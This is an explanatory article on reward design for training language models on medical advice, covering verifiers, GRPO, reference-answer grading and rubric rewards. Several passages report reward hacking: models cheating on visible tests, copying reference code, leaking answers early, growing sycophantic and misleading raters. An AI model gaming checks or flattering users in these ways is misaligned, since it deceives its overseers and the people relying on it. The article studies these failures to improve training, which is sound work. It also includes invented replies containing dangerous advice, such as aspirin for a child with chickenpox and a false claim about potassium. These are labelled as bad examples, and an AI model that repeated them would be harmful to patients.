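# Rubric and Reference-Answer Rewards for Medical and Open-Ended Advice

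## What is a verifier, and why does medical advice lack one?

To train a language model with reinforcement learning, researchers have it write several answers to a question, score each answer, and update the model's weights to make the high-scoring answers more likely. They call the model the *policy* and the score the *reward*. Rubric and reference-answer rewards come from a second language model, the *grader*, which compares each answer with a written list of criteria (a rubric) or a stored answer. Since 2025, researchers have used these rewards to extend a method that worked in mathematics and programming to questions that no program can mark, especially medical ones.

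A *verifier* is a procedure that automatically decides whether an answer is correct. Verifiers are easy to write for competition mathematics because each problem has one right number. The model writes out its reasoning and puts the final answer in a box, and a short program compares that answer with the known result. For code, the program runs a set of tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero on such checks, plus an equally weighted reward for correct formatting. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Nobody graded the reasoning, and checking the final answer was enough for this kind of problem.

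Suppose a parent writes that her two-year-old has had a fever since yesterday and asks what to do. A reply can be entirely true and still be bad because it leaves out the signs that should send the family to hospital tonight, or mentions them so late that the parent may miss them. Sending every feverish child to the emergency department avoids missing a serious illness but is useless as advice. A good reply should perhaps first ask whether the child is drinking, and it should state what nobody can tell from a message. Two competent paediatricians would write different replies, so a reply can't be graded by whether it exactly matches a stored answer.

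Waiting for the outcome doesn't help much either, because the developer seldom learns what happened to the child. Most children with a fever recover whatever the advice was, so even a known recovery would be little evidence that the reply was good. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) lists factual correctness, completeness, relevance, safety and quality of reasoning as things an open-ended answer has to get right at the same time, and no single check covers them all.

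### Rewards from people and rewards from programs

The older way to train on questions like the parent's is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use many of these choices to fit a *reward model*, a network that gives any answer a score r. The usual fitting rule, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))). Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 0 or 1 as the gap widens. Developers then train the policy on the reward model's scores. This works for any question on which people can state a preference, including the parent's question about fever, but the reward model predicts people's approval.

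*Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a training recipe for open models, introduced the name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. RLVR keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function. A correct answer receives a fixed reward (10 points in that recipe), and any other answer receives zero. RLHF and RLVR both usually subtract a penalty for KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities for its answers have moved from those of the starting model.

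DeepSeek used both kinds of reward. For reasoning tasks it used no learned reward models, because it had seen them lead to *reward hacking*, in which the policy raises the measured reward without improving, or while worsening, what the reward was meant to measure. For general conversation it had no verifier, so it used reward models for helpfulness and safety. It used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage, because longer training on preference rewards risked reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* names writing as a task for which a dependable reward is hard to build and calls large-scale reinforcement learning on such tasks an open challenge.

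Models hack program checks too. *Countdown-Code* (2026) documents models that pass the visible tests by cheating, and the cheating carried over to harder programming problems outside the training set. In *Kevin* (2025), an experiment in training models to write fast code for graphics processors, early policies copied the reference implementation that they were supposed to replace. The developers then tightened the check so that any answer that called the standard library's operators scored zero. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a biased reward from a verifier points to a faulty specification, whereas a biased reward from preference data reflects what the raters actually favoured. A developer can repair a faulty test, but it is much less clear what to repair when the reward model has accurately learned that people like agreement.

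### From scores to training: GRPO

Much of the work on rubric rewards uses *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), a training algorithm introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, PPO, needs an extra network, often about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to each prompt and uses their average reward as the estimate. Each answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, within limits on how far one update can move the policy.

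Take four replies to the parent, with made-up rewards. The mean is 0.5 and the (population) standard deviation about 0.22.

| Reply | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | +0.3 | +1.34 |
| B | 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.45 |
| C | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.45 |
| D | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.34 |

Training reinforces A strongly and B a little, and makes C and D less likely. If the grader wrongly gives D, the worst reply, a reward of 1.0, the mean rises to 0.7 and D gets the largest boost, +1.34. B drops from +0.45 to −0.45 even though its text hasn't changed, so the update makes a decent reply less likely. One wrong score thus distorts the training signal for the whole group. If all four replies get the same reward, none differs from the mean, and the group provides no training signal.

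The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers tend to sample more answers per prompt than in ordinary RLHF because the method depends on comparing answers within a group. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 and *DeepSeek-R1* used 16. The arithmetic is the same whether the rewards come from an exact match, a reward model or a grader with a checklist, so it was technically easy to replace the verifier with a grader. For the same reason, the algorithm does not protect the policy from inaccurate scores.

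### What people approve of

Researchers have catalogued the weaknesses of approval as a reward for years, and several of them matter for advice.

Length is the best-documented bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that longer answers are overrepresented among the preferred ones in preference datasets, that reward models learn length as a stand-in for quality, and that RLHF turns a slight skew in the data into a large one. Methods that reduced the link between reward and length also lowered the reward models' overall accuracy and more than doubled failures on prompts where people did want the longer answer.

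*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied how assertive answers were and found that annotators preferred assertive ones, and that the tone distorted their judgement of errors. Overall preference scores also gave too little weight to factual mistakes. The models in that experiment are long obsolete, but there is no particular reason to think human raters have changed. *compar:IA* (2026), which covers the French government's public arena for comparing models, warns that voters may favour longer, more confident, emoji-rich answers over cautious ones of similar substance. It treats many such effects as ordinary human judgement rather than annotation error. Sentences like "it is hard to tell from here" tend to lose votes, even though that may be the most valuable sentence in a reply to the parent with the feverish child.

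If raters favour answers that affirm what the user already believes, the learned reward scores those answers higher, and optimisation can amplify this bias towards agreement, known as sycophancy. Written principles do not reliably prevent it. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a reward model fitted to a language model's judgements gave sycophancy a positive weight, even though the principles behind those judgements discouraged it.

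Polish also belongs on the list. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared reward models with human judges on answers altered to be longer, more structured, vaguer, more flattering or heavier in jargon. The reward models' preference for structure and flattery was fairly close to that of the human judges, but they favored jargon and vagueness much more, so some of the bias arises after human preferences are collected.

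The worst weakness for medicine is probably that raters cannot see some errors. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that ordinary RLHF raised people's false-positive rate, the rate at which they accepted a model's wrong answers, by 24% on questions about long texts and by 18% on programming tasks. The models tested here are also old, but the mechanism is general. If raters reward answers that look right, training makes answers look better, and a parent is poorly placed to notice that an answer has left out a warning sign.

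Adding raters would not necessarily help. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions can share a bias, which checks for disagreement between them will miss.

### Over-optimisation

A flawed reward can still be useful for a while. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how long. Human labels cost too much for the many measurements they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then trained a policy on a proxy's score and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising during training, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell.

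They fitted curves to this. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Under reinforcement learning the gold reward followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α stands for the early gain and β for the rate at which the proxy's errors eat into it. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at log d = α/β − 1. Larger proxies and more comparison data gave better gold scores. A KL penalty, the standard safeguard, did not raise the peak in their set-up; it worked like stopping early, though they cautioned that this might depend on their settings.

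Independent bell-shaped noise in the proxy cannot fully explain the fall in true quality. If the proxy were just the true reward plus such noise, hard selection on it would deliver less true quality than the score indicated, but would never make true quality fall. A plausible cause is systematic error, where the proxy overrates certain kinds of answer and the policy therefore produces them more and more often.

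The experiment used GPT-3-era models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) built on it in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asking how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, log M or K. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, which raises the limit set by the data by only about 41%. Using a larger KL budget than the data supports risks over-optimisation. Both experiments used a model as the truth, so neither shows where the peak lies for a medical grader, or how a developer who sees only the proxy score would recognise it.

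### Partial verifiers

Even a program that checks mathematics makes mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier by how often it accepts an incorrect answer (a false positive) and how often it rejects a correct one (a false negative). The same two error rates describe a *partial verifier*, which catches some errors in an answer but cannot certify that the whole answer is right. For example, a grader checking the criterion "tells the parent when to seek urgent care" might credit a reply that says only "see a doctor if you are worried", and it might reject one that lists the danger signs in words the grader fails to connect with urgency.

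The balance between the two errors varies a good deal from grader to grader. Mahmoud and colleagues had several language models apply medical rubrics to answers from a small model before it had trained on any of their scores. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited a criterion in 10.3% of its verdicts and wrongly rejected one in 6.8%. Qwen3-30B-A3B wrongly credited 37.1% and wrongly rejected only 1.0%. For GPT-5, the figures were 4.4% and 3.0%. A verdict counted as wrong if it differed from the majority vote of three leading models, with no physician on the panel, so these rates measure disagreement with a stronger panel. In training, false credit is probably the more dangerous error, because each instance gives the model an easier way to earn the same score.

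In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) present rubrics as a middle ground between binary correctness and preference rankings, and show that RLVR is formally a rubric with a single criterion, "matches the known answer". In mathematics that criterion settles the whole question and a program can apply it, whereas a medical rubric has many criteria, none decisive, and a language model judges whether each one is met. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore insist that rubric rewards are still proxies.

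Splitting a judgement into criteria may turn some of it into checks and leave the rest dependent on the grader's approval. A grader has little room for personal taste when deciding whether an answer "states that a baby under three months with a fever needs to be seen today", but plenty when deciding whether it "explains the risks clearly".

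## How can a reference answer serve as a reward?

Grading is less subjective when the grader only checks whether a response agrees with a good answer stored beforehand. The stored answer can be the letter of an exam option, a diagnosis of a few words, or a full page of advice, and the comparison becomes less exact as the answer gets longer.

### Matching a letter

Medical licensing exams supply thousands of questions with a known correct option, so a program can mark the answers as it marks mathematics. In *Med-RLVR*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried this on a small scale. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters and no instruction training, on 10,178 questions from MedQA, a set based on US medical board exams. The training data contained no examples of medical reasoning. The program first checked that each response had its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its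 answer inside another. A badly formatted response scored −1. Otherwise, a wrong letter scored 0 and the right letter scored 1.

As a baseline, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the same model to output the correct letter directly. The two models did about equally well on unseen MedQA questions, but the model trained by reinforcement learning was about 8 percentage points more accurate on 818 health questions from another test, MMLU-Pro. The researchers credit this to reasoning that generalises, and they may be right. But the baseline had learned to answer without any reasoning, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of thinking before answering.

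The reward checked the format of the reasoning tags but ignored the text inside them. Partway through training, the policy began to open its reasoning with the answer ("The correct answer is C") and justify it afterwards. When the researchers penalised this, the policy used other wordings that gave the answer away early. They also tried a negative reward for wrong letters, which slightly lowered accuracy and made the shortcuts more frequent. Multiple-choice questions also make guessing more likely to succeed. With five options, a blind guess earns the full reward one time in five, whereas a blind guess at the answer to an algebra problem almost never does.

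The best models have since come close to a perfect score on MedQA. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested fourteen models on four sets of medical questions in September 2026. Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna tied for the best MedQA score at 94.7%, compared with an expert baseline of 87% and a pass mark of 60%. Even a model with 9 billion parameters reached 91.9%. Models have more room to improve on the other sets. On MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, the best score was 83.8%, compared with 90% for experts.

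Saturation is a practical problem for training. When a policy already answers 95% of questions correctly, every answer in many GRPO groups gets the same reward, so those groups provide no training signal.

A high exam score is also weaker evidence of medical ability than it seems. Nananukul and Kejriwal gave twelve of the models 2,576 of the questions again without the options, and used Claude Sonnet 5 to compare the free-text answers with the key. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The two models specialised for medicine, MedGemma 4B and 27B, lost the most (40.0 and 37.6 points). Nananukul and Kejriwal attribute the drop to models using the options to eliminate implausible answers or recognise the right one. Some of the drop is probably an artefact, though, because the researchers did not reword the questions to work without options. One item ends "the true statement is", which has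 many right answers without the list.

Memorisation seems to explain less. The strongest models could reconstruct about a quarter of the hidden questions from the options alone. But when given the options, the twelve models averaged 81.0% on questions they could not reconstruct, compared with 88.4% on those they could.

### Matching a diagnosis

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*, removed the answer options from multiple-choice exam questions before training. They started with 192,000 questions and dropped short ones and those that three small models all got right. They then used GPT-4o to discard questions that might have more than one correct answer and to rewrite the rest as open questions, which left about 40,000. One question describes a 51-year-old man with worsening breathlessness, an irregular heart rhythm and a weakened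 heart, and asks for the most likely cause. The reference answer is "chronic supraventricular tachycardia".

Conditions and drugs go by many names, so a program that searches for the reference answer's exact words rejects many correct responses. Chen and colleagues therefore used GPT-4o as the grader. They gave it the response and the reference answer, and it returned "True" or "False". The reward was 1 for a match, 0.1 for a mismatch, and 0 for a response that skipped the reasoning stage. In a manual check of 200 verdicts, GPT-4o was right 96.5% of the time in the first stage of training and 94.5% in the second. Searching for the exact words was right only 70.5% and 74.5% of the time.

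In the first stage, GPT-4o searched for chains of reasoning that led to the reference answer, and the policy learned to imitate them. The second stage trained the policy with reinforcement learning, using the grader's verdicts as the reward. The table gives average accuracy over seven sets of exam-style questions.

| Model size | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
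| 8 billion parameters | 55.4% | 59.8% | 63.9% |
| 70 billion parameters | 70.3% | 71.0% | 73.4% |

On the smaller model, reinforcement learning raised scores by an average of 3.6 points when the policy reasoned at length before answering and 1.1 points when it answered directly. These gains are on tests with fixed answers, which contain no advice to a patient. Chen and colleagues prohibit clinical use of the model because it may still produce inaccurate content.

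Calling GPT-4o to grade every answer is expensive. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked whether one small grader could compare answers in many subjects, including medicine. They took college-level multiple-choice exam questions in at least 48 subjects and kept only the correct option, as the reference answer. Qwen2.5-72B judged a policy's answers to these questions and to a set of school mathematics problems. They then trained a grader a tenth the size of Qwen2.5-72B on 160,000 of these judgments.

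The small grader reads only the last non-empty line of a response, together with the question and the reference answer. It can return a binary reward of 0 or 1, or a soft reward roughly equal to the probability it assigns to a match. If it assigns a 70% probability, the answer earns about 0.7. The soft reward measures the grader's confidence in a match, not how close the answer is to being right.

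On the multi-subject test, the untrained policy scored 15.0%. Training raised this to 24.2% with a string-matching reward, 27.3% with the small grader's binary reward and 31.2% with its soft reward. With another training algorithm, the binary and soft rewards performed equally well. As the training set grew from 20,000 to 100,000 questions, the score of the policy trained with string matching fell from 26.2% to 16.9%, while the score of the one trained with the grader's binary reward rose from 30.8% to 35.0%.

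However, the large model whose judgments were used to train the small grader also scored the test, so a policy that had learned the large model's quirks would score higher for them. Su and colleagues compared the large model's judgments with GPT-4o's and found close agreement (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was above 0.88 on the multi-subject questions). But two language models can make the same mistake, and no subject expert checked either model's judgments. The results are grouped by broad field, with no separate figure for medicine.

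Graders that compare answers with a reference can also accept responses with no content. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that fine-tuning the grader on augmented data makes it more robust.

### A correct diagnosis with dangerous advice

Suppose the two-year-old's fever comes with itchy blisters, and the reference answer is "chickenpox". Here are four made-up replies, with the rewards from HuatuoGPT-o1 and the advantages that GRPO would compute from them. (Chen and colleagues used PPO, but the point is the same.)

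| Reply | Diagnosis | Advice | Verdict | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Chickenpox | Paracetamol for discomfort; lists the signs that need urgent care | True | 1 | +1 |
| B | Chickenpox | Aspirin every six hours; no need to see a doctor | True | 1 | +1 |
| C | Chickenpox or another viral rash | No aspirin; have someone look at the rash today | False | 0.1 | −1 |
| D | Eczema | Moisturiser | False | 0.1 | −1 |

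Doctors avoid giving aspirin to children with chickenpox because of the risk of Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that damages the liver and brain and can be fatal. Reply B still gets the full reward, so training makes its whole text more likely, including the part about aspirin. Training also makes Reply C less likely, although it is safe and honest about its uncertainty.

A and B score the same, so the reward favours neither aspirin nor paracetamol, and the advice drifts towards whatever happens to accompany correct diagnoses in the policy's samples. A capable grader might mark the aspirin down anyway, but it is told to compare the reply with the reference, which is one word. An invented test result or a missing danger sign would pass in the same way.

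The problem gets worse when the model also gathers the information, for example by asking questions and ordering tests. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) points out that a reward for the final action alone can favour a policy that reached the right answer by a procedure that would fail in a slightly different case.

Some successors from 2026 try to assess more than the final answer. In *CURE-Med* (2026), GPT-4.1 scores clinical equivalence with the reference on a continuous scale from 0 to 1 and gives partial credit on open questions for a correct conclusion reached by valid reasoning. A program could add smaller rewards for using the right language and format, and *CURE-Med* combines all the rewards in a weighted sum. *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a separate model to search medical sources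 and decide whether a chain of reasoning contains an error. This covers some of what a check of the final answer misses, but the model also learns from stored labels (it earns a reward when its verdict agrees with the label), so it depends on someone having already judged the reasoning correctly. Either design could miss the aspirin, because the diagnosis and the reasoning behind it could both be sound.

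### Rating closeness to a long answer

The reward can take a response's advice into account only if the reference answer also contains advice. Gunjal and colleagues use a reward of this kind as a baseline for comparison with rubrics. GPT-4o-mini receives the question, a reference answer written by an expert or a stronger model, and the policy's response. It rates the response against the reference from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness, coherence and helpfulness, and the training code rescales the rating to between 0 and 1. If the reference for the chickenpox case warned against aspirin, the grader would have a reason to mark reply B down.

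The grader decides how much to mark down a response that differs from the reference. One medical question in the dataset asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The reference answer multiplies his base deficit by his weight and a constant, 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents, but recommends giving only about 150 because correcting the acidosis too fast is dangerous. A response that did the same arithmetic but recommended all 780 would share most of its content with the reference. It might get a 3 or a 7, and the score alone wouldn't show whether the grader had noticed the dose.

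A grader can just as easily make the opposite error and mark down a good response because it differs from the reference. For some causes of acidosis, doctors treat the cause and may give no bicarbonate, so a response that first asked what was wrong with the man could be good medicine and still look unlike the reference. The reference also doesn't help the grader judge additions. If a response contains everything in the reference plus a claim about another drug, the grader has to rely on its own knowledge to check that claim.

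Developers can make the comparison more specific. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey, describes matching entities, such as diseases, drugs and findings, as a promising reward for longer medical texts. A simple version counts how many of the reference's entities appear in the response, but it would score "give aspirin" and "never give aspirin" the same because both name the same drug. Developers can also turn the reference into a list of separate criteria, which made a somewhat better training reward than the overall rating in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments.

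### When the reference is the problem

All these rewards assume that the stored answer is the right one to compare with. To make that assumption hold, Chen and colleagues discarded questions without a unique answer, which is sensible for an exam but removes most of what patients ask. If the stored answer to the worried parent is one paediatrician's reply, the reward penalises an equally good reply from another, and the policy learns one doctor's habits as though they were medical facts. Storing several references helps only with the alternatives that someone thought to write down.

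Correct advice also depends on place and date. In 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force lowered the age at which it recommends routine mammograms from 50 to 40, while England's screening programme starts inviting women at 50. A 45-year-old who asks whether she is due for one should get a different answer in Boston than in Leeds, and a reference answer written in Boston in 2023 may now be out of date there. A reward based on that reference would keep reinforcing the old recommendation until somebody updated the reference, and it would also penalise a reply that asked where she lived.

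Some reference answers are wrong from the start. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) audited the test set of MedCalc, a benchmark of clinical calculations, by running five copies of an automated auditor on each item. At least four of the five flagged the label as suspicious in 279 of 1,047 cases (26.6%). Physicians agreed with the auditor in all seven cases they reviewed at that stage, an encouraging result from a very small sample. For *Medmarks* (2026), a practising physician reviewed samples from MedQA, MedMCQA and two other sets and found questions that were ambiguous, clinically misleading or impossible to answer without a missing image.

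Nananukul and Kejriwal studied the same problem using the 107 questions that all twelve models in their main comparison missed. On 94 of these, at least eight models gave the same "wrong" answer. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the answer key wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107. No clinician ruled on these cases, so in some of them the key may be right and the models may share an error.

A wrong reference does more damage as the policy improves. Suppose the policy writes sixteen answers to a question whose reference is wrong, and fifteen of them are medically correct. The one that repeats the reference's mistake gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0. The mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so GRPO gives the mistaken answer an advantage of +3.87 and each correct answer −0.26. If half of the answers had repeated the mistake, each of those would have had an advantage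 of only +1.

*Scalable Stewardship* proposes keeping questions that can't be answered from the information given, but changing their reference answers to "N/A" so that a model is rewarded for declining to answer.

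## How does a rubric turn advice into a score?

A grader comparing a response with a reference answer has to decide which differences matter. A *rubric* leaves less of this to the grader, because it lists beforehand what a good response to the prompt should contain or avoid and how much each item counts. For the parent of the feverish two-year-old, one item might be "tells the parent to seek urgent care if the child is hard to wake".

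Each item in a rubric is a *criterion*. Its *weight* is positive if it describes something the response should do and negative if it describes a fault. The grader reads the prompt, the response and the criterion, then marks the criterion "met" or "not met". Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* that the idea comes from educational measurement.

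Developers used written standards in training before they used rubric rewards. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model pick the better of two answers according to a short written principle, then trained a preference model on its choices. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) came closer to a rubric in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. They broke OpenAI's example safety policies into yes/no statements such as "Response contains a short apology". A grader estimated the probability that each statement was true, and they added a weighted sum of these probabilities to an ordinary reward model's score.

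### The weighted sum

Number the criteria from 1 to k. Let w_j be the weight of criterion j, and let c_j be 1 if the response meets it and 0 if it doesn't. The rubric reward is

R = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / W₊,

where W₊ is the sum of the positive weights. If penalties push the result below 0, the training code sets it to 0. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, a software framework for rubric grading, use this formula, and so does *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026). Rao and Callison-Burch add a rule for rubrics that list only faults, where W₊ would be zero. The score then starts at 1 and falls by the share of the total penalty weight that the response incurs.

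RLVR is the case where k = 1. Its only criterion is "matches the known answer", with a weight of 1, so the formula reduces to R = c₁. With more criteria, a response can earn part of the reward, so responses that all miss the main point can still get different scores. GRPO can then learn from groups in which an exact match would have scored every response 0.

Gunjal and colleagues divide by the sum of all the weights, including negative ones, to make rewards comparable across prompts. In GRPO, a different positive denominator would leave the advantages unchanged unless some scores hit the limits of 0 or 1, because all the replies in a group share a prompt and a rubric, and GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation.

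### Two answers about bicarbonate

The question about the 65 kg man with severe acidosis has a rubric of seven criteria. Its reference answer calculates 780 milliequivalents of bicarbonate but recommends about 150. The two answers below are invented to illustrate the scoring and are not medical guidance.

The cautious answer cites the man's weight and blood results and explains that a base deficit of 40 means severe acidosis that needs careful treatment. It recommends 100 milliequivalents followed by a new blood test, because correcting the whole deficit quickly could harm him. It doesn't use the formula.

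The recited answer also cites his results and says that the deficit calls for care. It uses the formula to get 780, then recommends 150 over four hours without explaining why the dose is so much smaller or what too much bicarbonate would do. It also says that nobody needs to check potassium because bicarbonate has no effect on it, but bicarbonate can lower potassium.

| Criterion (shortened) | Weight | Cautious answer | Recited answer |
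|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula: base deficit × weight × 0.3 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Explains that a partial correction avoids complications | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Shows the steps leading to 780, then notes the adjusted dose | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Mentions that the base deficit means severe acidosis needing caution | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | 3 | 3 | 3 |
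| Does not mention the risks of rapid overcorrection | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Score** | | **9/22 = 0.41** | **17/22 = 0.77** |

The false claim about potassium doesn't lower the recited answer's score, because no criterion mentions potassium. A grader could get all seven verdicts right and still return 0.77. If the recited answer scored above its group's average, training would reinforce the false sentence along with the rest, as with the aspirin advice.

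The cautious answer loses most of its points because it gives a different dose and reaches it by different reasoning. A verifier that checked only for "150" would have scored the cautious answer 0 and the recited one 1. The rubric gives the cautious answer some credit but still ranks it below the recited one.

The size of the gap depends partly on the weights, which people choose. For training, Gunjal and colleagues replaced the numerical weights with one value per category: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for "pitfalls" (common mistakes). They say the pitfalls are worded positively, so a response earns the points by avoiding the mistake. With these values, the cautious answer would score 2.6/5.3 = 0.49 and the recited one 3.7/5.3 = 0.70, which reduces the gap from 0.36 to 0.21.

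### One rating for the whole rubric

Gunjal and colleagues call the weighted sum *explicit aggregation*. In their alternative, *implicit aggregation*, the grader receives the prompt, the response and the whole rubric, with labels such as "Essential" instead of numerical weights. It returns one overall rating from 1 to 10 (a *Likert score*), which the training code rescales as before.

A grader that considers all the criteria together might mark the recited answer down for its false claim about potassium, although the grader's instructions are to rate how well the response satisfies the rubric. It might also take no points off the cautious answer for choosing another dose. But if the rating is a 6, nobody can tell which considerations led to it. With explicit aggregation, a developer can look up the verdict on each criterion and see where the points came from.

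Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 responses per question, and their medical rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, so one question needs about 120 verdicts under explicit aggregation but only 16 ratings under implicit aggregation. Rao and Callison-Burch nevertheless have the grader judge each criterion in a separate call, because its score for one quality can otherwise affect its score for another. They also cite evidence that models asked to rate answers on a scale tend to give many of them the same number. Such ties would give GRPO less training signal.

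Gunjal and colleagues got somewhat better training results from implicit aggregation than from fixed weights. They consider fixed weights brittle and hard to tune but easier to interpret, and they leave the choice to the developer.

### Generic and specific criteria

The bicarbonate rubric is *instance-specific*, meaning its author wrote it for one question. A *generic* rubric applies the same criteria to every question. Gunjal and colleagues tested a generic rubric with four equally weighted criteria: the response has no factual errors, answers all essential parts of the question, is concise, and meets the user's practical needs.

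The generic rubric's first criterion covers every factual error, including the false claim about potassium. But the grader has to know, without help from the rubric, that the claim is false and whether 150 milliequivalents is a sensible dose. An instance-specific criterion supplies that knowledge but doesn't cover errors its author didn't foresee. As a training reward, the generic rubric did worse than instance-specific rubrics, which Gunjal and colleagues attribute to its missing the requirements and common mistakes of particular questions. Combining the two would be an obvious remedy for the potassium problem, although the general criterion would still depend on the grader's medical knowledge.

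Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Health-SCORE*, tried to get most of the precision of specific criteria at a lower cost. They started with physician-written criteria from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, using only the part in which models work with health data such as laboratory results. They grouped criteria with similar meanings, so that one about invented patient details joined one about invented laboratory results, and cleaned up the groups by hand. This left 29 reusable criteria. For each new prompt, a model rates each criterion's relevance on a five-point scale, and only the most relevant ones count. A response gets +1 for meeting a positive criterion, −1 for meeting a negative one and 0 otherwise, so all the criteria used have equal weight.

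### Wording a criterion

A grader should be able to apply a criterion without working out the medicine. In *PanCanBench* (2026), a test about pancreatic cancer, the standard is that a pre-medical undergraduate could apply each rubric accurately. To meet this standard, an author could replace "recommends a safe dose" with "recommends about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours", but a grader would then reject every other safe dose. The author could instead state an acceptable range, if physicians agreed on one.

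*RubricArmor* (2026) calls for criteria that are self-contained, check one requirement each and don't overlap. But the first and fourth criteria in the bicarbonate rubric overlap. Both give credit for the same arithmetic, which is therefore worth 8 of the 22 points. The fourth also checks two requirements, showing the calculation and noting the adjusted dose.

Suppose a third answer uses the man's data, shows the arithmetic and recommends all 780 milliequivalents at once, without mentioning the risk. A strict grader would give it 5 points for the formula, 3 for the data and −1 for ignoring the risk, a total of 7. A lenient grader might also give it the 3 points for the steps, raising the total to 10, one more than the cautious answer. One lenient judgment on a badly constructed criterion can therefore place an answer recommending the full dose, which the reference answer treats as dangerous,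 above a careful one.

*Rubricon* (2026), a system for writing and refining rubrics automatically, applies two tests to a criterion. It checks whether a response could satisfy the criterion and still be wrong about the central question, and whether a response could reach a valid answer by another route and fail the criterion. If either is true, the system drops the criterion or reduces its weight. The formula criterion does badly on both tests because the full-dose answer meets it and the cautious answer does not.

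Negative criteria need the most care, because "met" could mean either that the response has the fault or that it avoids it. Rao and Callison-Burch use the first meaning, so a "met" verdict subtracts points. The grader instructions for *RubricHub* (2026), a collection of model-written rubrics, give an example in which a user asks whether smoking is good for you and the model says no. The criterion is "fails to give the user accurate information". The answer is accurate, so the correct verdict is "not met", even though the answer is good. *LexRubric* (2026), a legal benchmark, explains the same point to its grader over several paragraphs.

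Other developers use the reverse convention. Under a grader prompt in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026), a response passes a criterion about something to avoid only if that thing is absent. This works if the weight is positive, but if the weight is negative, the grader penalizes responses that avoid the thing. In the bicarbonate example, the cautious answer would drop to 8/22 and the recited answer would rise to 18/22. The change is small only because the penalty is small, and *LiveMedBench* (2026), a medical benchmark, allows weights down to −10.

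The examples that Gunjal and colleagues publish show how easily a criterion's wording can conflict with its weight. Their medical pitfall describes a fault ("Does not mention the risks…") and has a weight of −1, so an answer with that fault loses a point. Their science example also has a weight of −1, but it says that the answer "must not incorrectly assume" something. If this criterion is read literally, an answer that avoids the incorrect assumption meets it and loses a point.

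If used consistently, adding a point for avoiding a fault and subtracting a point for having it are equivalent for GRPO, because both produce the same differences between answers' scores. The exception is when scores are clipped at 0. A score that penalties have already brought down to 0 isn't lowered further by another fault, whereas a positively worded criterion would still separate the answer with that extra fault from the one without it.

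*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) avoids the sign problem by using only positive weights and starting every criterion with "Reward for".

### Who writes the rubric

Physicians are the obvious people to write rubrics, but they are expensive, and HealthBench used 262 of them to write its 48,562 criteria. Shah and colleagues recruited 20 clinicians to write rubrics for software that drafts medical notes from recorded consultations. Each clinician compared three to five draft notes for a case, picked the best and worst, and then wrote criteria.

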